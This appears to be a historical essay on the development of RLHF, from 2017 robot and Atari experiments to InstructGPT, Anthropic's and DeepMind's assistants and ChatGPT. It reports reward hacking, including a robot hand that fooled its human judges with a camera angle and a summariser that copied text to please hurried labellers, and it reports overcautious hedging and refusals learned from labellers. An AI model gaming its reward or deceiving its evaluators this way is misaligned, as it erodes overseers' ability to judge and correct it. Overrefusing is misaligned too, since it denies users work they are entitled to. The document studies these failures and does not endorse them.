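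The person judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every moment, so the reward model scores each moment, adds up the scores over each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose it scores three moments of one clip at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, and three moments of another at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so it predicts that the person will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. One comparison can't show which of the three moments the person liked, but over hundreds of pairs, the kinds of moment that recur in preferred clips get high scores.

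The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which turns a predicted probability of p into 0.9p + 0.05. This matters most when one clip is obviously better. If the totals differ by 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip about a 0.005% chance of being chosen, and one careless click produces a loss of 10. With the 10% assumption, the chance is 5% and the loss is 3, so a few mistakes do less damage. To save human time, the researchers trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs the models disagreed on most. This crude shortcut made the results worse on some tasks.

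### Results on robots and Atari games

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure how well it had learned. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task required between half an hour and five hours of their time.

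On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons of clips came close to agents trained on the real reward. The researchers also tried replacing the people with a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward. With 1,400 of its answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward directly, perhaps because the reward model had learned to reward the behaviour that usually comes just before success. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, people's answers worked better than the program's. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which proved to be a useful hint.

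Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them and often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer comparisons made by the program. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that plays at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely learns that overtaking earns points. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the real score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback* that the method failed completely on a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout.

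These results are less solid than the number of tasks suggests. Each result from training with human feedback came from a single run, while the others were averaged over several runs. One of the researchers also supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks when time ran short.

The best-known result came from a task with no score. One of the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The robot had about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip. Other agents learned to run on one leg (800 comparisons) and to drive level with other cars in Enduro instead of passing them (about 1,300).

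### How the agents went wrong

In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that on screen it appeared to be holding the object, and the people judging the clips approved. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges estimate depth.

When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern forever. According to Leike and colleagues, the agent kept exploring after the feedback stopped and reached situations nobody had judged. The reward model overestimated the value of those situations, and the agent learned to seek them out.

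Both of these are reward hacking, but they need different fixes. In Pong, the judges never saw the endless rallies and would have marked them down if they had. Collecting comparisons throughout training fixes this, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns. With the robot hand, the judges saw the bad behaviour and rewarded it, so more of the same feedback would only have strengthened it. The white lines worked because the researchers already knew what a real grasp looked like and could see why the judges had been misled. The robot hand fits the sceptics' case, that people will notice failures and repair them, well enough, but that case depends on somebody being able to tell that the judges are wrong.

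### What was new in 2017

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as APRIL and its successor, the earlier French systems that learned from an expert's comparisons of whole attempts. They adapted their method of asking for comparisons of short segments largely from a 2012 method by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who had tested it on simulated answers. TAMER had already learned a reward model from real people's feedback, on simpler tasks.

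"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" described its main contribution as scale. APRIL and its successor handled robots with four degrees of freedom, meaning four independent ways of moving, or small worlds with a limited number of situations, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by hand. The new robot tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents learned from the picture on the screen without hand-made features. Deep neural networks made this possible because they learn their own features, but they need far more data. By using short clips, the team gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work had, for less than ten times as much human time.

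People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model stood in for them the rest of the time. The researchers estimated that this cut the need for human interaction by a factor of about a thousand. They also estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. With the two costs that close, there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further. For video games at least, this was good evidence against the old objection that human evaluation cost too much.

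It was an engineering advance in that the researchers made a known method work on problems that had been out of reach. They were members of safety teams and gave safety as their reason for the work.

### From a failed prototype to GPT-2

Christiano thought language was the most important area for this research and planned to have a version for language models by the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who later led the GPT-2 paper, helped him build a prototype. It used an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The results did not look promising enough to justify a larger version. Transformers, the type of network behind all the GPT models, were not yet available.

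Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He also wanted to start with RLHF on language and then go beyond it. In 2018 he put together a larger team. The team had to build much of the software for training large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

The team reported its first results in September 2019 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers working through Scale AI read four possible continuations of a text and picked the best. The reward model gave each continuation a score, and the predicted probability that a labeller would pick it was exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than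 two options.

The first two tasks were about style. The model had to continue a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive way. After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices made no clear difference. The team also trained a model to score well on a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, which suggests that even for a quality as simple as cheerfulness, a ready-made classifier was a poor substitute for asking people.

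The drift penalty here kept the text from becoming too unlike what the reward model was trained on. The team also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style. Without the penalty, one continuation began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which is upbeat but incoherent.

### The summariser that learned to copy

Summaries were harder. The team collected 60,000 human choices each for Reddit posts and news articles. The labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

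The model mostly copied. On Reddit posts, 71% of its sentences came word for word from the original, and on news articles 98% did. It chose what to copy with some skill, usually skipping openings such as "hi" or "hello", but labellers slightly preferred a simpler method that copied the first three sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for the copying: they had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When they checked 30 of the copying model's summaries of each type themselves, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19. That model paraphrased, but it often swapped names or joined unrelated facts. Copying was therefore partly a sensible response to what the labellers had been asked to reward.

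That doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, which the researchers thought were accurate and captured the overall message better. OpenAI's team concluded in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that labellers wanted to work fast, so they chose any summary that copied. When picking the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

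So the training had worked as designed but produced something its designers did not want. The reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded, and the language model had learned to provide it. Every measurement based on the labellers' choices therefore looked excellent. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose judgments had trained it. They caught the problem because the summaries were short enough for them to read some themselves. This was a more realistic version of the robot hand failure, since the judges could be misled simply because they were in a hurry, without a deceptive camera angle.

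An accident showed how completely the model's behaviour depends on the reward signal. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce whatever labellers rated lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also affected the drift penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, even after innocent openings, and labellers kept giving it the lowest ratings, which reinforced the behaviour. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

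### Better labels and larger models

Ziegler and colleagues blamed their disappointing summaries mainly on poor data quality. They had collected labels continuously while the model trained, and Scale struggled to filter out careless work with only about half an hour to return answers. The researchers planned to collect labels in large batches instead.

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. For their next study, Stiennon and colleagues managed labellers differently. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. They trained the contractors, answered questions in a shared chat room, held individual video calls, and kept checking whether the contractors' choices matched the researchers' own. The final dataset held about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit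 posts.

The models were larger as well, and this time the summaries were good. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones about 70% of the time. Labellers liked longer summaries, though, and the models had learned to write the longest they could. Correcting for length lowered the figure to 65%. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all of their human feedback had been about Reddit posts.

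Human feedback improved summaries more than making the model nine times larger did, and OpenAI pointed out that feedback was therefore a more cost-effective way to get good results on a particular task. That would matter to any company selling a language model, whatever it thought about the long-term risks of AI.

But the comparison somewhat favored RLHF. The large model had learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and many of these were not very good. The team said that because of the cost, they had not tried spending a similar budget on high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The study therefore shows that careful human feedback beats imitation of ordinary Reddit users. It doesn't show how much of the gain a company could have got by paying good writers instead, which matters for any estimate of what would have happened without RLHF.

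The same study included the test of excessive optimisation that produced garbled summaries of a would-be gymnast's post. Quality peaked when the predicted reward was about as high as that of the top 1% of human-written summaries. A team that only wanted a product would also have looked for the peak, but it would have had less reason to continue until the method broke down and ask labellers to grade the resulting summaries. Researchers who expected later systems to optimise much harder had good reason to find out what that would do.

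### What RLHF was supposed to lead to

From the start, the researchers gave both capability and safety as reasons for the work. Christiano and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by saying that a way to handle goals that are hard to specify would greatly expand the impact of reinforcement learning, before raising the worry that AI systems' objectives might differ from human values. In its announcement, OpenAI put safety first and called the method a step towards AI systems that don't need people to write down their goals. Ziegler and colleagues said that applying the method to language could improve capability by correcting mistakes that a model makes in its own writing and that imitation never exposes. They said it also mattered for safety, because it allowed training to include requirements such as "don't lie" and was a step towards methods for supervising more capable systems.

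Some of what the researchers wrote about safety was publicity, and OpenAI's 2017 announcement also advertised jobs on its safety team. But they wrote it years before RLHF had any commercial success, so they can't have invented the safety motive afterwards to claim credit for ChatGPT.

They also had specific plans for what came next. All of these were forms of scalable oversight:

- In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the improved model helps with harder questions.
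- In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.
- In recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), people first use human feedback to train AI assistants on tasks they can judge. The assistants then help them judge harder tasks, and so on upwards.

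Each of these trains a model on human verdicts that are slow and expensive to get, which RLHF had made practical. They also require people and AI systems to discuss complicated things, so the team was very interested in language. The white lines in the robot-hand experiment used a similar idea in a very simple form, improving what the judges could see without changing how the agent was trained.

The methods meant to follow basic RLHF ran far behind schedule. Christiano had hoped for a first prototype of amplification with language models by the end of 2018, but by 2020 his team was only beginning to study simple cases in which people needed AI help with parts of a task. He later said that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred.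 Only basic RLHF was ready in 2020, and its developers had never expected it to be enough for very capable systems.

### Scaling up models in order to align them

Anthropic published a conversation between its founders, who had previously worked together at OpenAI. In it, Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models "weren't smart enough" for it. Another founder added that the scaling research took place within the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI progress would help people take both the team and safety seriously.

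"The whole reason" is probably too strong. Amodei was looking back years later, as head of a company whose strategy is to build powerful models in order to make them safe, and the remark fits that strategy very well. He had led the GPT-2 and GPT-3 work with Radford, and OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to want more capable models. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues named data quality as the limiting factor and didn't say that their model was too weak. The 2020 study both improved the data and enlarged the models, so its results can't show which mattered more.

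There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that the desire to do RLHF was one of the reasons for building larger models. The 2017 prototype had failed with a weak language model. The two projects also shared researchers. Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Amodei were among the six people who wrote the GPT-2 paper and the eight who wrote the 2019 paper on human feedback. Brown, who had worked on the Atari experiments, became the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Another of Anthropic's founders recalled that they had also been excited about language models for a separate safety reason. People had worried that a powerful AI might not understand human values at all, and a model trained on human writing would have to learn a good deal about them.

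At OpenAI in these years, some of the people who most wanted to make models behave well were also making them larger, partly for that purpose. This makes it hard to treat safety research and capabilities research as the work of two separate groups. People who believe that safety researchers should avoid speeding up AI can reasonably hold the scaling work against these researchers. Christiano later thought that their part in training large language models was a stronger reason to think they had done harm than anything they did on RLHF.

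Without the alignment researchers on Amodei's team, GPT-3 might have arrived later or in another form, and so might the need for something like RLHF. We therefore can't simply assume that, without them, a product team would still have had GPT-3 in 2020 and only needed to work out how to make it follow instructions.

Making models larger is different from aligning them. More capable models made RLHF possible, but the 2020 comparison of small and large summarisers showed that size alone didn't make models write the summaries people wanted.

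### Which parts came from where

Almost every component of the 2020 system had appeared elsewhere first. The formula for human choices, the reward model and the drift penalty all came from older research in statistics, robotics and dialogue systems. The base models came from OpenAI's own language research, in which some of the alignment researchers took part. The reinforcement learning algorithms are hard to credit to either ordinary engineering or alignment research. John Schulman was the first author of the papers on TRPO, which trained the simulated robots, and proximal policy optimisation, which trained the language models. Both algorithms were general-purpose, but Schulman also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and Christiano in 2016.

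The alignment teams contributed by combining these parts and making them work on a much larger scale, first with deep networks in simulated worlds and then with large pretrained language models. Along the way, they learned how to manage labellers and how far they could trust a reward model. Much of this knowledge is practical, and another company would have needed it to copy the method.

The alignment researchers were not far ahead of everyone else in their work on language. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that Florian Böhm's group had built its summariser at the same time. They described their own work as larger in scale and broader in aim, because they wanted to study human feedback in general, while Böhm's group had looked more closely at news summaries. Working at a larger scale also required money. Training OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summariser with reinforcement learning took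 the equivalent of about 320 days on a single GPU, and OpenAI noted that many researchers could not get that much computing power. The alignment researchers had it because they worked at a company that was building large language models anyway, partly at their urging.

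## 2021 and 2022: from research method to ChatGPT

By the end of 2020, OpenAI's alignment researchers had used RLHF to train a model that wrote good summaries. Over the next two years, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind used it to train general-purpose assistants, models meant to carry out any request a user can put into words. Google and others built similar models without RLHF in the same period, which provides some evidence of how far developers could get by other means.

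### How OpenAI built InstructGPT

OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020. Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, told the AI monitoring company Arize that GPT-3 had excited people because it might do useful intellectual work, such as summarising a news article. But users had to trick it into doing this. Any product team would have recognised that as a problem. At OpenAI the alignment team worked on it, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. Leike had come from DeepMind in 2021 to replace Paul Christiano, who had left at the start of that year.

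The team first needed instructions to train on. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so contractors wrote the first prompts, basing some of them on what companies had said they wanted when they joined the waiting list. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT to imitate the contractors' answers and let customers try it on a test page. The prompts customers typed there became the main source for training the final version. About 46% of these prompts were requests to write something, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for help with brainstorming and 8% were chat.

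OpenAI's customers were using a supervised instruction-following model before the RLHF version existed. The alignment team was improving a product that already partly worked, and customers' requests determined what it learned to do.

OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had passed a screening test for noticing harmful text and for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. During training, OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user, even when a request might be harmful. In the final evaluations, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about. The researchers left the question of when a model should refuse a request to later work because it involved difficult design decisions. As a result, InstructGPT usually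 followed instructions. When a prompt asked for maximally biased text, it produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### What the small model beat

The project's best-known result is that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model with 175 billion. The larger model had not been trained to follow instructions by imitation, though some readers have assumed it had. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, makes this mistake in *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on how alignment research advanced AI capabilities. If Ngo were right, the result would be striking evidence that RLHF is better than imitation, because people would have preferred a model trained with RLHF to an imitation-trained model more than a hundred times its size.

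The larger model was plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say so in the abstract, and they add in the main text that the result held even when they gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples. The confusion comes from the paper's first figure, which shows how often each model's answers beat those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues chose that model as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range. GPT-3 is one of the models compared with it in the figure.

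The small InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and rankings, while GPT-3 was trained on neither. The preference for its outputs over GPT-3's therefore shows that training on human data helped OpenAI's customers more than a hundredfold increase in size. It can't show how much of the benefit came from RLHF rather than from imitating demonstrations.

Comparing two models of the same size is a better way to answer that question. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time, a large improvement. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues ranked the supervised model above GPT-3 with examples, so InstructGPT should have beaten GPT-3 with examples more often than it beat the supervised model. The margins of error are two and four percentage points, so this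 discrepancy may be chance, but the percentages are a rough guide at best.

The 73% also overstates what a developer would gain by choosing RLHF over imitation on a fixed budget. InstructGPT was trained on the same demonstrations as the supervised model plus rankings for 33,000 prompts, and the team didn't test how well the supervised model would have done if contractors had spent the ranking time writing more demonstrations. RLHF also took about twelve times as much computation as supervised training, but this hardly mattered because both took a tiny fraction of what GPT-3's original training required.

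Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labellers, who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group, whom the model had been trained to please. The model had therefore not just learned the quirks of a few individuals, though it could still have learned to exploit weaknesses that most people share.

More specific measures gave mixed results. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no fewer without that request. It was also no less biased. The supervised model was the least toxic, but people liked its answers to these prompts least, possibly because they were very short. Even after the team mixed ordinary text prediction into the training to limit the damage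 to other abilities, InstructGPT remained worse than GPT-3 at translating from French and on two reading comprehension tests. Strengthening the drift penalty instead didn't fully restore those abilities and reduced the reward much more.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it responded that there were too many unknown factors to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward answers that acknowledged the limits of the model's knowledge. The problem was a milder version of one from 2019, when labellers rewarded accuracy and the summariser learned to copy.

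### Instruction tuning and LaMDA

Google's FLAN and the BigScience collaboration's T0, both from 2021, used a cheaper method called instruction tuning. Researchers take the many existing public datasets for particular language tasks, such as film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and rewrite each example as a request with an answer. A review becomes the question "Is this review positive or negative?", followed by the review and the correct word. The model learns to imitate the answers across many kinds of task, and several studies found that it then does better on kinds of task it has not seen. The method needs no human rankings, and most of the human work is already done because the datasets are already labelled.

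Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the full-size GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, using about a million examples from each collection. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. RLHF was only part of the reason, because OpenAI's own supervised model, trained on about 13,000 prompts, also beat both versions roughly 70% of the time or more. The supervised model and the FLAN and T0 versions had all learned by imitation, so the difference between them must have come from the data.

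Public datasets mostly cover tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and questions with short answers. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI knew this from its customers' requests, and it tested the models on similar ones. Part of InstructGPT's lead over the academic methods was therefore an ordinary commercial advantage that a company with no interest in alignment could also have had.

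Google's chatbot LaMDA came closer to RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), the paper on Anthropic's assistant, describes how LaMDA differed from Anthropic's work. Google's raters rated each reply separately instead of comparing two replies. LaMDA learned from this data both to imitate replies and to tell good ones from bad. It also used outside information to make its answers more accurate. Google wanted the conversation to be interesting, helpful, factual and safe, goals that overlap a great deal with those of the alignment researchers.

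A model that can judge replies needs little change to serve as a reward model. A developer can use it as a filter, by generating several replies and sending the user the best one, or as the reward for reinforcement learning. Google used its model as a filter. This is good evidence that a large company would collect human judgments and train on them for its own reasons, but weaker evidence about whether it would have gone on to RLHF.

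LaMDA also had a different purpose. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LaMDA and its predecessor Meena were very good at chat, but that the examples Google published were mostly for fun, with the model playing a character, rather than for practical jobs such as reorganising a user's code. Google might have built a more useful assistant if it had asked its raters to judge that kind of practical work.

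### Anthropic's two assistants

Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and several other OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic, where they continued this line of work. Amanda Askell, who had worked on InstructGPT, was the first author of Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021). Askell and her colleagues set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. They worried that failures in more powerful future systems could be devastating. They wrote that earlier alignment research had mostly dealt with narrow systems or theory because there were no general-purpose AI systems to study, and that language models had changed that.

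They shared the concern that aligning extremely capable systems would be a different kind of problem. But they thought researchers should first align the models they had, then see how the methods held up as models grew. If researchers kept failing, they would at least have a persuasive argument for more caution.

Their first method used hardly any human feedback. They put 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words, in front of the user's message. Two of the researchers wrote them without much refinement. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models given these conversations often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because doing so fitted the assistant's character. The long prompt made small models worse at other tasks but had little or no such effect on large ones. To avoid including it every time, the researchers trained a model to assign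 the same probabilities to text without the prompt as it had with it.

This was a surprisingly good assistant for so little effort, and any company with a large language model could have made one. But Askell and colleagues expected the approach to have limits. A model that imitates an honest expert may sound honest without being honest, for example by implying that it can book a flight when it cannot.

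They then compared models trained to imitate good answers with models trained on people's preferences, measuring how often each picked the better answer. On tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarising, the models trained on preferences did much better, and their lead tended to grow with model size. On tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as judging whether a program passes its tests, there was little difference. This was further evidence for RLHF on the open-ended requests people make of an assistant. But the experiment tested only whether models could recognise good answers, so the researchers could only predict that reinforcement learning would turn this ability into better writing.

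Bai and colleagues tested that prediction in April 2022. Crowdworkers talked to the model about whatever they liked and saw two replies at every turn. Some wanted help with a task and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one. The researchers could train a reward model on both sets of judgments by reversing the second group's choices.

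Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at judging which reply was better on the other. Training on a mixture largely solved this, especially for larger models. The resulting assistant was helpful and much harder to provoke than one trained only to help. The team also retrained the models about once a week and gave the crowdworkers the new versions, which improved both the data and the assistant. Crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of hired professional writers 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against assuming this would carry over to real tasks.

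They also measured how the reward grew as the model drifted from its starting point. They used a quantity called the KL divergence, which is the average, over the model's own responses, of the logarithm in the drift penalty. For much of the training, they found that

gain in reward ≈ c × √KL

where c is a constant for a given training run. If a KL of 4 brings a gain of 1, then a gain of 2 requires a KL of 16. A relationship like this is natural for small changes to a model, because the average reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and the KL changes in proportion to its square.

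A higher reward did not always mean that the assistant had improved. To test this, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant to score well on only one of the two models. The assistant's scores from both models rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave it higher scores than the other did. Larger reward models were less prone to this inflation.

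RLHF didn't make large models less capable, which was the result with the clearest commercial significance. Small models got worse at standard tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no worked examples, and about the same when given some. RLHF also made models trained on code better at programming. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". This is close to the weak form of the sceptics' claim, that companies will align their models because aligned models are better products, although the evidence for it came from people who had set out to study alignment.

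Ngo is harsher about Anthropic's early work, arguing that Anthropic invented assistants so that it would have something to align, instead of making existing assistants safer. That gives Anthropic too much credit, since Google already had chatbots and OpenAI was working on InstructGPT. But Ngo is right that a company could describe this work as either alignment research or product development without changing much of what it did.

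### Sparrow

DeepMind's project followed from Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI, where he had started the work on human feedback for language models. According to Ngo, DeepMind had paid relatively little attention to GPT-2, because the few people there who thought seriously about human-level AI expected it to come from agents in simulated worlds. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's CEO, doubted that a system could understand the world from text alone. Irving argued that text already contained what people had learned from experience. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and he later led the development of the chatbot Sparrow.

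*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how DeepMind's Sparrow used Google to support its answers. When it needed evidence, Sparrow wrote a search query, and software added a short extract from the results to the conversation before Sparrow replied. DeepMind also divided good behaviour into separate rules and had people judge each one individually, so it could then train classifiers to detect violations. In Anthropic's system, people interpreted "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. Rules make it easier to identify what a model is doing wrong, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down. In one test of gender stereotypes, scored from −1 (always challenging them) to 1 (always reinforcing them), Sparrow scored 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.06 of Chinchilla, the DeepMind model it was based on.

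Hassabis later admitted, in a remark that Ngo quotes, that he had expected the project to fail "because just using RL seemed too easy." The team went ahead anyway, and Hassabis came to believe that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

This is some of the best evidence from these years that alignment researchers made a difference inside a company. DeepMind had money, talent and a parent company with an obvious use for chatbots, but its chief executive didn't think this method would work. It took a researcher who had used RLHF at OpenAI, and who wanted to go on to more advanced methods of supervision, to pursue it. On the other hand, an idea that seems too easy also takes little effort to try, so DeepMind might have tried it before long despite Hassabis's doubts.

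DeepMind did not rush to turn Sparrow into a product. In March 2023, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that a wider release was still planned for some time that year. Hassabis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that users' reaction to ChatGPT had surprised him, but the technology had not, because he already knew such systems.

The people behind InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow had worked together. Irving, Amodei, Brown and Askell had all been at OpenAI, and Leike had worked on the 2017 experiments from DeepMind's side. The three projects show that alignment researchers who knew the method could take it to new employers and make it work again. Because the projects were not independent discoveries, they provide little evidence of how soon people outside that group would have tried RLHF for chatbots.

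### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

Kara Manke of UC Berkeley reports that a different group developed ChatGPT, OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, which Schulman led. Schulman was sympathetic to safety research but had worked mainly on reinforcement learning algorithms. He moved his team to language models after GPT-3.

By 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web and also learned from human feedback. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers him giving a safety reason for the project, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. A company building a search product would want the same thing, but the safety reason was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

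Schulman told Patel that the second version clearly should hold a conversation, because people who ask a question often want to ask another, and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant. The team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and soon found that the model was good at helping with code. They kept web browsing as a feature but later gave it less emphasis, because the model's own knowledge was already so broad. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

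Chat was a side project for much of 2022, while OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort went into the instruction-following models that customers were paying for. When GPT-4 finished training in August, the company used the same methods on it, and the results were so exciting that people "forgot about chat for a little while", as Schulman put it. But the model was unreliable and sometimes unhinged. Schulman's team kept working on chat and eventually combined its data with the instruction data.

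The chat format made human feedback work better. Schulman thought the instruction models' task, to continue a text in a helpful way, was poorly defined and confused both the model and the labellers. Most people, however, have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. Their judgments gave the model a more coherent personality and made it better at recognising its own limits. This improvement came from asking people a question they found easier to answer, not from a new algorithm. OpenAI had earlier made a similar gain by training its summary labellers more carefully.

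The labellers also shaped ChatGPT in ways nobody had planned. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Leike recalled that the model picked up its habit of starting answers with "As a language model trained by OpenAI" in training, because labellers ranked such answers highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the model had learned in the same way to refuse many requests.

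None of the people Heaven interviewed thought ChatGPT was a technical breakthrough. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, said it used the same language model as OpenAI's instruction-following system and a similar training method, with some conversational data added. OpenAI called it a sibling of InstructGPT in its announcement. Schulman, who led the product, said its raw abilities on standard tests were not very different, but it was more accessible and easier to use. Leike, an alignment researcher, said the company had made it "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". Both were describing much the same improvement. Schulman also thought repeated supervised training could have got fairly close to ChatGPT without RLHF. Whether it could have became central to later arguments about credit.

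### Why OpenAI released it

The team thought the launch was risky. Techyes (2024) reports that the team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and that Schulman argued for keeping it general. Earlier chatbots had not done well, and Facebook had just withdrawn its Galactica model because it made up research. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4.

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that would help it learn the system's strengths and weaknesses from users. Leike told Heaven that it is very hard to foresee everything that will happen once people use such a system. Agarwal said that problems the company already knew about had become more urgent because ChatGPT was so popular. When users got around ChatGPT's safeguards, OpenAI added those examples to the training data. The sceptics had said AI would become safe this way, through use and correction, and Leike,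 the head of OpenAI's alignment team, agreed with much of this. But he also said that developers should deal in advance with the problems they could anticipate, and that ChatGPT still failed a lot.

Before the release, OpenAI staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave. They found problems, but Agarwal said that GPT-3.5 had the same ones and was already available. Schulman's main worry was that ChatGPT invented facts. The team released it after limited tests suggested that it was somewhat more factual and safer than other models. That is a reasonable standard for a small improvement to an existing product, but it did not account for the product becoming enormously popular, which nobody at OpenAI expected.

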